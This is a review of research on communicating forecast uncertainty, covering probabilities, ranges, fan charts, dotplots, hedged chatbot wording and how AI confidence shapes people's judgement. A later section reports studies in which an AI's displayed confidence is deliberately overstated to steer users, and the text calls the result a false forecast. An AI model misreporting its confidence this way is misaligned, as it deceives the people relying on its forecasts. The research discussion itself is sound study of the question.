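In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), 398 students each decided 130 times whether to close schools. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 if heavy snow fell while schools were open, so closing was the better choice when the chance of heavy snow was above 33%. Each time, they saw one forecast made two days ahead and another made one day ahead, based on real forecasts of a 2017 storm. Half the students saw only the predicted inches of snow, and the other half also saw the chance of six or more inches.

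The probability helped students tell when closing was the better choice. With it, their odds of closing were 44 times as high on those days as on other days, compared with 23 times as high without it. But the gain in points was tiny. The expected loss per decision averaged 1.43 points with the probability and 1.47 without, and the difference estimated by a statistical model was 0.06. Over 130 decisions, that is 5 to 8 points, or about 16 to 24 cents of the students' cash bonus.

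A format can noticeably improve people's choices without saving them many points. One reason is that the forecasts ran from 0 to 17 inches of snow, and people don't need a probability to decide to close when the forecast is 17 inches. Another is that errors near the threshold lose few points. At a 40% chance of heavy snow, staying open loses 2.4 points on average, while closing loses 2.

Most of the errors (65%) came from staying open when closing was better. Burgeno and Joslyn attribute this to a known tendency to gamble when every option involves a loss. Their instructions, which asked students to advise closing if they expected six or more inches of snow, may have contributed. Someone who sees a 40% chance of heavy snow should still advise closing, even though they don't expect it.

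The students also treated a change between the two forecasts as a sign of uncertainty. For each inch of difference, the range of outcomes that wouldn't surprise them grew by about 0.6 inches, and their odds of closing rose by 44%. The revisions made them more cautious in general, whereas the probability led them to close mainly when closing was worthwhile.

These gains depend on calibration. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, heavy snow fell half the time regardless of the stated chance, and adding the probability had no effect. For the 2023 experiment they corrected the historical probabilities, which had understated the chance of heavy snow when it was high, by as much as 25 percentage points in some groups (Burgeno, 2022, *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*). The 2023 result therefore applies to forecasters whose probabilities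 someone has already checked.

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the chance of freezing made more accurate decisions than those who saw only an estimate of the overnight low.

Ranges did worse in a task where people had to choose an amount. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked people how much of each product to make for the following week. Each missing unit cost either twice or half as much as each surplus one, so planners should make more when shortages cost more and less when surpluses do. Participants saw a point forecast, a 50% range or a 95% range. The ranges didn't improve their decisions and made them adjust less to the unequal costs.

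A range may not help planners decide how much to make. Suppose demand follows a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and each missing unit costs 2 while each surplus one costs 1. Making 109 units is best and costs about 22 on average, while making 100 costs about 24. The 95% range runs from 61 to 139, but it doesn't show that 109 is the best choice. A cautious planner who made 139 to be safe would have an average cost of about 40. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule for using the ranges, and calculate that applying it to 85% ranges would bring decisions close to the best possible.

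### Probabilities next to an AI's answer

Most experiments with AI ask people to pick an answer, such as whether a borrower will repay, and count every error equally. The best choice then depends only on whether the probability is above 50%, which the AI's answer already shows. A person who knows nothing that the AI doesn't should accept that answer. Showing the probability can improve decisions only by stopping people from overriding the AI when it is probably right, or by helping people with extra knowledge see when to use it.

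In the best-known test, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 445 people to classify 40 cases each, from data on incomes, credit or students' grades. Some people had no AI, some saw the AI's answer, and others saw its answer with a probability. The answer alone improved accuracy a great deal. Adding the probability improved it a little more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the probability outperformed the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its answer.

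In a second experiment with 600 people, half saw a single probability and half saw a spread of probabilities, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as dots. Accuracy didn't differ between a single probability and a spread (p = 0.60) or between needle and dots (p = 0.69). Under the benchmark, a spread around the probability of a yes-or-no answer shouldn't help because it doesn't change the best choice, though Marusich and colleagues had expected it to improve accuracy. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so it can't confirm the small gain in the earlier experiment.

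The conditions were also favorable because the researchers knew the true answers and used them to check that the uncertainty was informative before showing it to anyone. They write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without that knowledge, which users of a real forecasting tool never have in advance.

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals in photographs. People who saw the AI's ranked suggestions were right 52% of the time. Those who also saw its probabilities were right 57% of the time, with no significant rise in confidence. Always choosing the AI's top suggestion would have been right 59% of the time.

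Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant gain from showing people the AI's probabilities along with its answer. On visual puzzles, people who saw both were right 60.5% of the time, the highest score among the groups with AI help, the lowest of which scored 53.5%. On questions from the law school admission test, people who saw both scored 47.0%, and those who saw only the answer scored 48.5%. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of five points like Subramanian's.

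A calculation by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the AI's probabilities contained information people didn't use. The researchers applied a rule to the puzzle answers afterwards, taking the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next and otherwise keeping the person's. The rule scored 69.5%, nine points higher than the same people scored themselves. Because the researchers devised the rule after the fact, that figure may overstate how well it works. Still, a presenter could use probabilities this way to decide which forecasts a person should look at, instead of leaving every reader to weigh them.

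### Ranges and fan charts

A range drawn as a bar has clear ends, which readers can easily mistake for limits. An 80% range of 60 to 220 coat sales doesn't mean that 230 is impossible. The bar also looks the same along its whole length, so it doesn't show whether sales are more likely to be near the middle or the ends.

Training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading intervals. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which researchers and doctors misunderstood how error bars, which mark a 95% interval around a result, relate to statistical significance. They found in their review that static interval plots often lead to errors, and that charts showing more of the distribution usually work better.

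A *fan chart* shows a forecast over time as a line inside shaded bands, which usually widen as the dates get further away. It suits a monthly sales or inflation forecast, and a shaded band did better than many separate lines in Leffrang and Müller's experiments. The bands normally apply to each date separately, but a reader may think they enclose the whole path. If a chart shows an 80% band for each of twelve months and the monthly errors are unrelated, the outcomes stay inside the band all year only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Real errors tend to persist from month to month, so the true figure is higher, but still below 80%. A fan chart therefore doesn't show the chance that a budget will last all year.

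### Dots and curves

A *quantile dotplot* shows a distribution as a small number of equally likely outcomes, drawn as stacked dots. Padilla and colleagues give the example of an overnight low with a mean of 34°F and a standard deviation of 2°F, drawn as 20 dots of 5% each. Three of the dots fall below freezing, so a reader can count a chance of about 15%. A reader with a cost-loss threshold of 20% would act if at least four dots fell below freezing. Readers with other thresholds can use the same chart with a different count.

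In the experiments that Padilla and colleagues review, people remembered distributions better and estimated probabilities more consistently with dotplots than with smooth curves. They also made better decisions involving risk with dotplots than with ranges, smooth curves or written descriptions. Counting may be easier because people encounter chances as counts in daily life. In one study the review cites, 21% of gynecologists correctly judged a patient's odds of breast cancer after a screening when given percentages. After training in converting percentages to counts, such as 1 woman in 100, 87% answered correctly.

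Marusich and colleagues' null result for dots is consistent with this, because their participants only had to pick the more likely of two answers and so had no reason to count the dots beyond a line.

A *cumulative curve* plots, for each value, the chance that the outcome will be at or below it. A reader who wants the chance of freezing finds 32°F on the horizontal axis and reads the height of the curve. Reading a height is more precise than judging an area under a bell curve, but many readers need to learn how to do it.

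Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, taught people to read these curves, excluded those who failed a check, and asked the rest to decide whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost 1,000 dollars a night, and a freezing night without them cost 5,000, so sending them was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. In an experiment with 156 people, the average participant began sending blankets only at 31%. At a 25% chance of freezing, not sending them costs on average 250 dollars a night more than sending them.

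These people had shown they could read the probability from the curve, but they seem to have gone wrong in working out when to act. Sarma and colleagues could infer a threshold from 83 participants' descriptions of their strategy. Only 17 used 20%, and 61 used a higher threshold. One participant described waiting for a 40% chance as the safe and conservative choice. The error is in the same direction as in the snowfall experiment, and it suggests that a presenter who knows the reader's costs should state the threshold as well as the chance, though Sarma and colleagues didn't test this.

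### Several forecasts on one chart

Sarma and colleagues also showed people seven forecasts at once and said that all the agencies behind them were reliable. Some participants saw seven curves, and others saw a *p-box*, a shaded area between the outermost curves with nothing marked inside. Both groups gave about three quarters of the weight to the worst case, although the researchers had expected the curves to make people average the forecasts and the p-box to make them focus on one edge. If the forecasts put the chance of freezing anywhere from 10% to 50%, people acted as if it were about 40%, rather than the average of about 30%.

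The spacing of the curves mattered more than the type of chart. In a second experiment, with 142 people, 19 of the 20 curves sat close together and one stood apart. When the lone curve was the mild forecast, people nearly ignored it. When it was the cold forecast, they moved towards the milder majority, and about 39% of them seemed to give the cold forecast almost no weight. A p-box would have looked the same in both cases because it hides the clustering.

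Whether it is wise to discount the one forecast that disagrees depends on why the others agree. Agreement among nineteen independent agencies is strong evidence, but agreement among nineteen runs of one language model that have read the same documents is not, and a chart of those runs could lead readers to dismiss the only run that found something different. There is also no agreed benchmark for choosing between conflicting forecasts, since some theorists would average them and others would guard against the worst case. Sarma and colleagues therefore reported how people decided but didn't score how well.

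### Win probabilities and trust over ten elections

Election forecasts raise a different problem, because a candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning are both percentages. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of winning is then about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide in a close race. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected vote is still 52%, but the chance of winning falls to 69%.

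Readers may also treat a likely outcome as certain. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can repeat a win probability accurately while privately treating it as closer to 0 or 100%, so that they take a 71% chance as a sure thing. A leading forecast gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning on the last day of the 2016 campaign, and many people lost trust in forecasts when Donald Trump won.

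Researchers disagree about whether probabilistic election forecasts keep people from voting. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) quotes a researcher whose team had studied the question for three and a half years. The team found that the framing of a forecast changes how people judge a race, but found no effect on their voting intentions.

One proposal is to drop the win probability from election forecasts and show only ranges or animated outcomes for the votes. Hullman (2020), in *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts*, doubts that this would work, because readers come for the chance of winning. They might try to work it out from the range, which is harder than reading a stated probability.

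To study trust over time, Yang and colleagues ran three experiments with 498 people from US swing states. Each participant followed ten imaginary presidential elections. Before each election, they saw a forecast on a realistic website. Afterwards, they learned who won and chose which website to use next time. The forecasts gave one candidate chances from 5% to 94%, and candidates won as often as forecast, so some favorites lost.

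| Experiment | Participants | Choice of display at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Text, dotplot or ranges | 300 | 44% text, 37% dotplot, 18% ranges |
| Dotplot or animated falling balls | 119 | 66% dotplot, 34% animation |
| Text or dotplot | 79 | 56% text, 44% dotplot |

People rated their trust in the displays almost equally on a scale, but their choices differed much more, so a survey question alone would not have revealed the preference. People were also more likely to return to a display after a correct forecast, although even a sound forecaster's favorites sometimes lose. Yang and colleagues marked each result on the forecast's distribution to show readers that an upset had been among the possible outcomes, but on average this had little or no effect.

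People acted differently on the same probability depending on how it was displayed. Participants could also pay to vote for their candidate. When that candidate had a 45% chance of winning, about 65% of people who saw the dotplot voted, compared with about 50% of those who saw text. The experiment doesn't show which display led to better decisions, and the display people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. Because text and dotplots did best with different groups of voters, Yang and colleagues suggest combining them.

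### Matching the display to the decision

No experiment here compares every display on every kind of decision, so the table combines their results with the logic of the benchmark.

| Decision | Suitable display | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act or don't act, with known costs | The chance of the event, with the threshold beside it | People who can read the chance often act too late |
| Act or don't act, with costs that vary between readers | A dotplot with a line at the critical value | Each reader can count to their own threshold |
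| How much to make or order | An amount suited to the costs, with the range beside it | A range alone didn't improve production plans |
| Which answer is likeliest, with equal costs for all errors | The answer, with a probability to flag cases for checking | The probability rarely changes the best choice |
| Planning over many months | A line with a shaded band, plus the chance of any critical event | The band doesn't show the chance for the whole period |
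| Weighing forecasts that disagree | Separate curves if the forecasts are independent, otherwise their outer bounds | Readers follow a cluster even when it is one opinion repeated |
| Following an election | A sentence with the chance of winning, plus a dotplot of the votes | Readers can see both the favorite and how close the race is |

A presenter can test a display on a few intended readers before relying on it. The presenter gives them past forecasts and the real costs, and asks them to choose before they see the outcomes. The difference between the average expected cost of their choices and that of the best choices is how much a better display could still save. If the readers also state the chance they read from the chart, the presenter can tell whether they misread it or misjudged when to act.

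## Wording the uncertainty when the forecast comes in a chat

Most people who ask an AI for a forecast get sentences instead of a chart. A sentence can give the probability of the event as a number ("There is a 70% chance that the bill will pass") or in words ("The bill is likely to pass"), or it can describe the forecaster's own uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I think the bill will pass"). Most of the evidence on how readers respond to these wordings comes from questions with known answers, so it may not fully apply to forecasts.

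### What "I'm not sure" does

People think less of human advisers who say they are "not sure", and they react similarly to chatbots. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. Half of the answers included a first-person hedge for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and an impersonal hedge for another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was right.

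| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedge, the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, and the impersonal hedge on none.

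Hedges placed at random made people more accurate because the AI was wrong half the time and people without it, who mostly searched the internet, did better, so depending on the AI less was likely to help. Kim and colleagues estimate that a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. On those figures, a random first-person hedge helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 / 11.4). For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that hedging at random would do harm if the AI were usually right.

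The gain in accuracy may also not carry over to forecasts, because people can't look up a future outcome, such as next winter's coat sales, the way they can look up a medical fact. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

The two hedges also led people to explain the AI's uncertainty differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. People who saw the impersonal hedge more often thought that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. So "I'm not sure" may be the better wording when the AI lacks information, and "it could go either way" when the outcome depends on chance.

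### Whether the hedge is in the right place

A hedge helps readers most when it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, and asked them to judge whether the AI had chosen the right piece. With the AI's usual message, participants accepted 78% of the wrong pieces and couldn't tell right pieces from wrong ones. When the message described the piece precisely and hedged on all the wrong choices and none of the right ones, they accepted 36% of the wrong pieces and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Part of this improvement came from the precise description.

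The researchers could place those hedges perfectly because they knew the answers. They also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance. People deferred to these hedges but did not make better judgements.

Models rarely hedge unless told to, and they don't do it very selectively. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with publicly available weights on 142 factual questions. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a reason for some doubt, but answers without one are still often wrong. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger models may hedge more selectively.

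Sadi and colleagues also removed a key detail from each question, so one became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions were not significantly more likely to contain a hedge, and only 5.7% of all answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. Forecasting questions often have similar gaps. "Will sales be good this winter?" doesn't define "good", so a user should check that the answer specifies the event and the date before using its probability.

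*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking individual uncertain words in an AI's answer made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. For a forecast, this is a reason to give one probability for the outcome instead of expressing doubts throughout the explanation.

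### What readers take "likely" to mean

On average, readers take "unlikely" to mean about 20% and "likely" about 70%, according to three reviews that Collins and Mandel (2019) used to choose phrases for their experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a longer list, compiled from earlier studies, with average values for 115 phrases ranging from "impossible" at 0% to "definite" at 99%, with "tossup" at 50%.

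People disagree about these phrases more than the averages show. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), three raters in each of five languages sorted chatbot phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Their agreement was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters had done well on a qualifying test, so ordinary readers may disagree even more.

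Chatbots also don't use these words quite as people do. Duan and colleagues found that models often attach less uncertainty to words such as "possible" than people do. A reader who sees "possible" may therefore overestimate the model's uncertainty.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues had bilingual people decide whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard geography questions or look them up. They relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in Japanese and so signals less doubt. The meaning of a numeric probability, such as a 70% chance, should vary less between languages.

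People can misread numbers if it isn't clear what they measure. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight people aged 16 to 29 discussed chatbot answers that came with a confidence percentage. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence".

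Warren and colleagues then tested labels, percentages and worded cues on 5,151 people. These had small effects on how people rated the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. For a forecast, "a 70% chance that the bill passes by June" is less confusing than "Confidence: 70%" because it ties the number to an event.

### Numbers, words and credibility

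Earlier experiments suggested that forecasters who use numbers keep more credibility after a bad outcome, but those experiments tested only forecasts that turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel also tested forecasts that turned out right. They asked 258 people to imagine a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Other participants read "likely" or "about a 70% chance". Each person imagined following the forecast and learning what the stock did, then rated the adviser.

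When the stock rose after a low forecast, the adviser who had said 20% seemed more credible than the one who had said "unlikely". When the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" seemed more credible. Both differences were large, at 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations. For high forecasts, the format made no significant difference whether the stock rose or fell.

Collins and Mandel explain this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the stock not rising and sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the stock rising, even though it describes about the same probability. If the stock then rises, the adviser who seemed to advise against buying gets more of the blame.

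When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about four in five don't happen. A word such as "unlikely" would be more credible than the number in those four cases, and the number would be more credible in the fifth. Credibility is therefore a poor reason to use numbers for low probabilities. A better reason is that readers can compare a number with the threshold at which they should act, and can later check whether the forecaster's probabilities were sound. In a second experiment, Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. They propose giving forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned arguments.

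### What readers infer from the rest of the answer

Readers also judge a chatbot's confidence from its explanation, and they judge it badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which readers didn't see. When a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

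Steyvers and colleagues compared explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words with shorter ones and with a single statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or a less certain version of it. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell correct ones from incorrect ones. A forecast with three paragraphs of reasons may therefore seem more certain than the same forecast in one line.

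Instructing a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but when instructed to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

Wording helps when it matches the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which people saw "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" when the model's probability was low, medium or high. These people judged the model's accuracy better, but their own answers were no more accurate, because few of them knew enough to correct the model. When people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone ordering coats can respond to an uncertain forecast by ordering fewer, an option that someone taking a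 quiz doesn't have. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first train a model to give sound confidence scores and then convert the scores into matching hedges.

Showing people an AI's probabilities may help them override its errors more than showing them an explanation. In the visual puzzles from Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who read a language model's explanation. But the people who saw probabilities also followed correct answers less often (75.8% against 84.2%), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

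Leaving the uncertainty out is even riskier. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers such as "The answer is..." even more than on emphatically worded ones. Readers seem to assume an answer is confident when it doesn't mention uncertainty.

### One forecast in four wordings

Suppose a shop should hire an extra assistant if the chance of selling 140 coats is above 30%, and the AI forecasts a 40% chance. No experiment has compared all four of these wordings on a forecast, so the predictions are extrapolated from the results above.

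| Wording | Likely response |
|---|---|
| "There is a 40% chance that you will sell at least 140 coats." | The shopkeeper can see that 40% is above 30% and hire, although many people wait for a higher chance than they should |
| "You are unlikely to sell 140 coats." | The shopkeeper may read this as about 20%, and as advice not to hire |
| "I'm not sure, but I don't think you will sell 140 coats." | The shopkeeper trusts the forecast less and relies more on their own guess |
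| "It's not clear, but it seems you won't sell 140 coats." | A similar but weaker loss of trust, with more of the doubt put down to the question than to the AI |

Only the first wording contains what the shopkeeper needs to decide. The other three suggest not hiring, although hiring is the better choice. If the shop then sells 90 coats, "unlikely" will probably make the AI look better than "40%" does, even though "unlikely" was the worse guide to the decision.

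A remark about the forecaster's limits is more useful when it identifies the missing information. A shopkeeper who reads "There is a 40% chance that you will sell at least 140 coats, but I haven't seen your sales from the last two winters" has a probability to act on and a specific reason to adjust it.

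## What AI forecasts do to people's own judgement

Most research on AI advice measures what people do while they can see the advice. But people also make forecasts without an AI, and when they have one, they still have to decide when to overrule it. Seeing an AI's probabilities every day could make people better or worse at both.

### The cell-image experiment

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues tested whether people become better calibrated just by seeing an AI's probabilities (*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, November 2026). They showed 300 novices photographs of white blood cells and asked for the probability that each cell was a *blast*, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged 100 more and saw the AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new cells without seeing answers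 or AI predictions.

Everyone saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human annotators' probability judgements. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore near-certain, at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells. The third saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

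| Display | Calibration error before the AI | Calibration error after | Correct classifications before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 3.8 points |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | About the same | 69.2% | 3.0 points |
| Labels only | 0.067 | About the same | 67.3% | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious display reduced calibration error, measured here as the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often the cells given those probabilities were blasts. Gains in correct classifications didn't differ reliably between the groups.

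The 0.02 fall in calibration error accounted for about two thirds of the cautious group's improvement in Brier score. When half the cells are blasts, this score is roughly 0.25 plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the probabilities separate blasts from other cells. The group's score began at about 0.255, slightly worse than if they had always said 50%, and ended at about 0.223. The rest of the improvement came from separating the cells better, and the other groups' gains in this were not reliably smaller.

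The participants had started out far too certain. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when the average person in the cautious group said 90%, the cell was a blast only about two thirds of the time. After the AI stage, it was a blast about 77% of the time. But people seem to have copied the AI's overall level of certainty without learning which cells deserved more doubt. An exploratory analysis that removed each person's general tendency to be too certain found that their judgements had become only slightly more informative, and the gain was no larger for the groups that had seen probabilities than for the group that had seen labels.

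That also explains why the well-calibrated display didn't help. A model that is right 94% of the time should usually be nearly certain, but a person who is right 70% of the time should not. Someone less accurate than the model can therefore become overconfident by copying its well-calibrated confidence. But anyone using the model to decide about a particular cell needs the accurate probability. If the cautious display shows 75% for cells that are blasts 95% of the time, a doctor who should act when the probability is above 90% will wrongly hold back.

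### Whether the result would carry over to forecasting

Hegeman and colleagues tested one image-classification task and measured learning in the same session. For the result to hold for forecasts, people would have to start out overconfident, see enough of the AI's probabilities to absorb its level of certainty, and keep what they had learned for weeks or months. Participants saw 100 predictions, each after committing to their own answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about next year's sales may see only one prediction and may not have made their own estimate first.

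The conflict may also be milder in forecasting. Many future events are hard to predict even for the best forecaster, so a well-calibrated AI will often give probabilities such as 35% or 60%, which already show readers a cautious forecast. The conflict would be strongest on questions that are easy for the AI but hard for people. Developers face a similar choice when they move a model's hedged probabilities away from 50%, as Alur and colleagues did. The correction improves the forecast, but it could remove hedging that restrains overconfident readers. Nobody seems to have tested this with forecasts.

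### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Other evidence suggests that users' confidence moves toward the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. People made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was about 80%. People were right about 64% of the time without it.

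While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%, and it stayed closer after the AI was removed. This shift happened even when people only watched the AI decide. People's accuracy didn't change. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared once the AI was introduced and didn't return.

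In the AI stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so drifting towards its level of confidence made their calibration worse. Another 25 were even more confident than the AI, so the drift improved theirs. Feedback on each answer weakened the drift, and with feedback the change was no longer significant after the AI was removed. No group worked without AI throughout, so practice could explain part of the change, although the effect of feedback is what one would expect if people were copying the AI.

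A shopkeeper who uses an accurate sales-forecasting tool for a year might become more confident in guesses made without it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a related pattern. People who declined an AI's advice were more confident when their answers were more complete, but among people who relied on the advice, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

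### Misstating the AI's confidence on purpose

If people respond to probabilities in predictable ways, a designer could adjust the probabilities to get better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Participants answered, saw advice, and could then revise their answer. They believed the advice came from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. They changed their response only about half the time, even though the advice was usually better than their own answer.

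The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The best change was to overstate the confidence without altering which answer the advice favored. In a test with new participants in Britain, this made final answers more accurate by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for photographs of cities. The gain was statistically significant across the British and American participants combined.

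An overstated forecast can bring people closer to the truth if they move only partway toward it. Suppose a client has an 80% chance of renewing a contract, and a manager who starts at 50% moves halfway to whatever the AI displays. The manager ends at 65% if the AI displays the accurate 80%, but at about 73% if it displays 95%.

The AI has now given a false forecast. A second manager who adopts the number in full will believe 95% and make commitments that are sensible only above 90%. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They defend the idea by arguing that people may not grasp what a probability of 0.7 implies, so a modified number can nudge them to absorb it. On this view, a display should be judged by the decisions it produces.

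AI advice can still improve people's accuracy when its stated confidence is wrong, but by less than when it is right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its stated confidence averaged 70%, by 7.2 points when it averaged 80% and by 6.5 points when it averaged 60%. People accepted more wrong answers when the AI overstated its confidence and rejected more right ones when it understated it. Only about a quarter of the people shown misstated confidence noticed the problem.

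The two studies probably disagree because the advice differed in quality. Vodrahalli and colleagues found their largest gains on the paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made people defer more would help. To choose a setting, a designer would have to know how much better the AI is than each user, since a setting that helps a novice could harm an expert.

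Telling people about the adjustment also has a drawback. In a repeat of the city experiment, the same researchers told participants about the AI's miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem, but they then trusted its predictions less and rejected good advice, and their final results were no better.

People learn to correct for adjusted confidence if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, and were told the answer each time. The AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a well-calibrated one. A manager who has learned that "95%" means 80% will move halfway to 80%, so the adjustment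 will no longer have an effect. Forecast users get feedback slowly, so an adjustment could keep its effect for years, but it would also misinform them for that long.

Hegeman and colleagues write that their result "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". They propose keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any adjusted signal meant for teaching. Overstating the AI's confidence helped people decide with the AI present, while understating it helped them judge alone later.

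There may be a way to tailor a probability to its reader without falsifying it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that when a person knows things an AI doesn't, the AI needs to be calibrated against the person's stated confidence as well as on its own information. If the manager says 60% before seeing the forecast and the model gives 80%, the tool would report how often clients renew for that pair of numbers. That is still a true frequency, although estimating it takes a long record of both. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best way to combine the AI's confidence with people's own is quicker to learn when the two line up perfectly.

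### When a whole group asks the same kind of model

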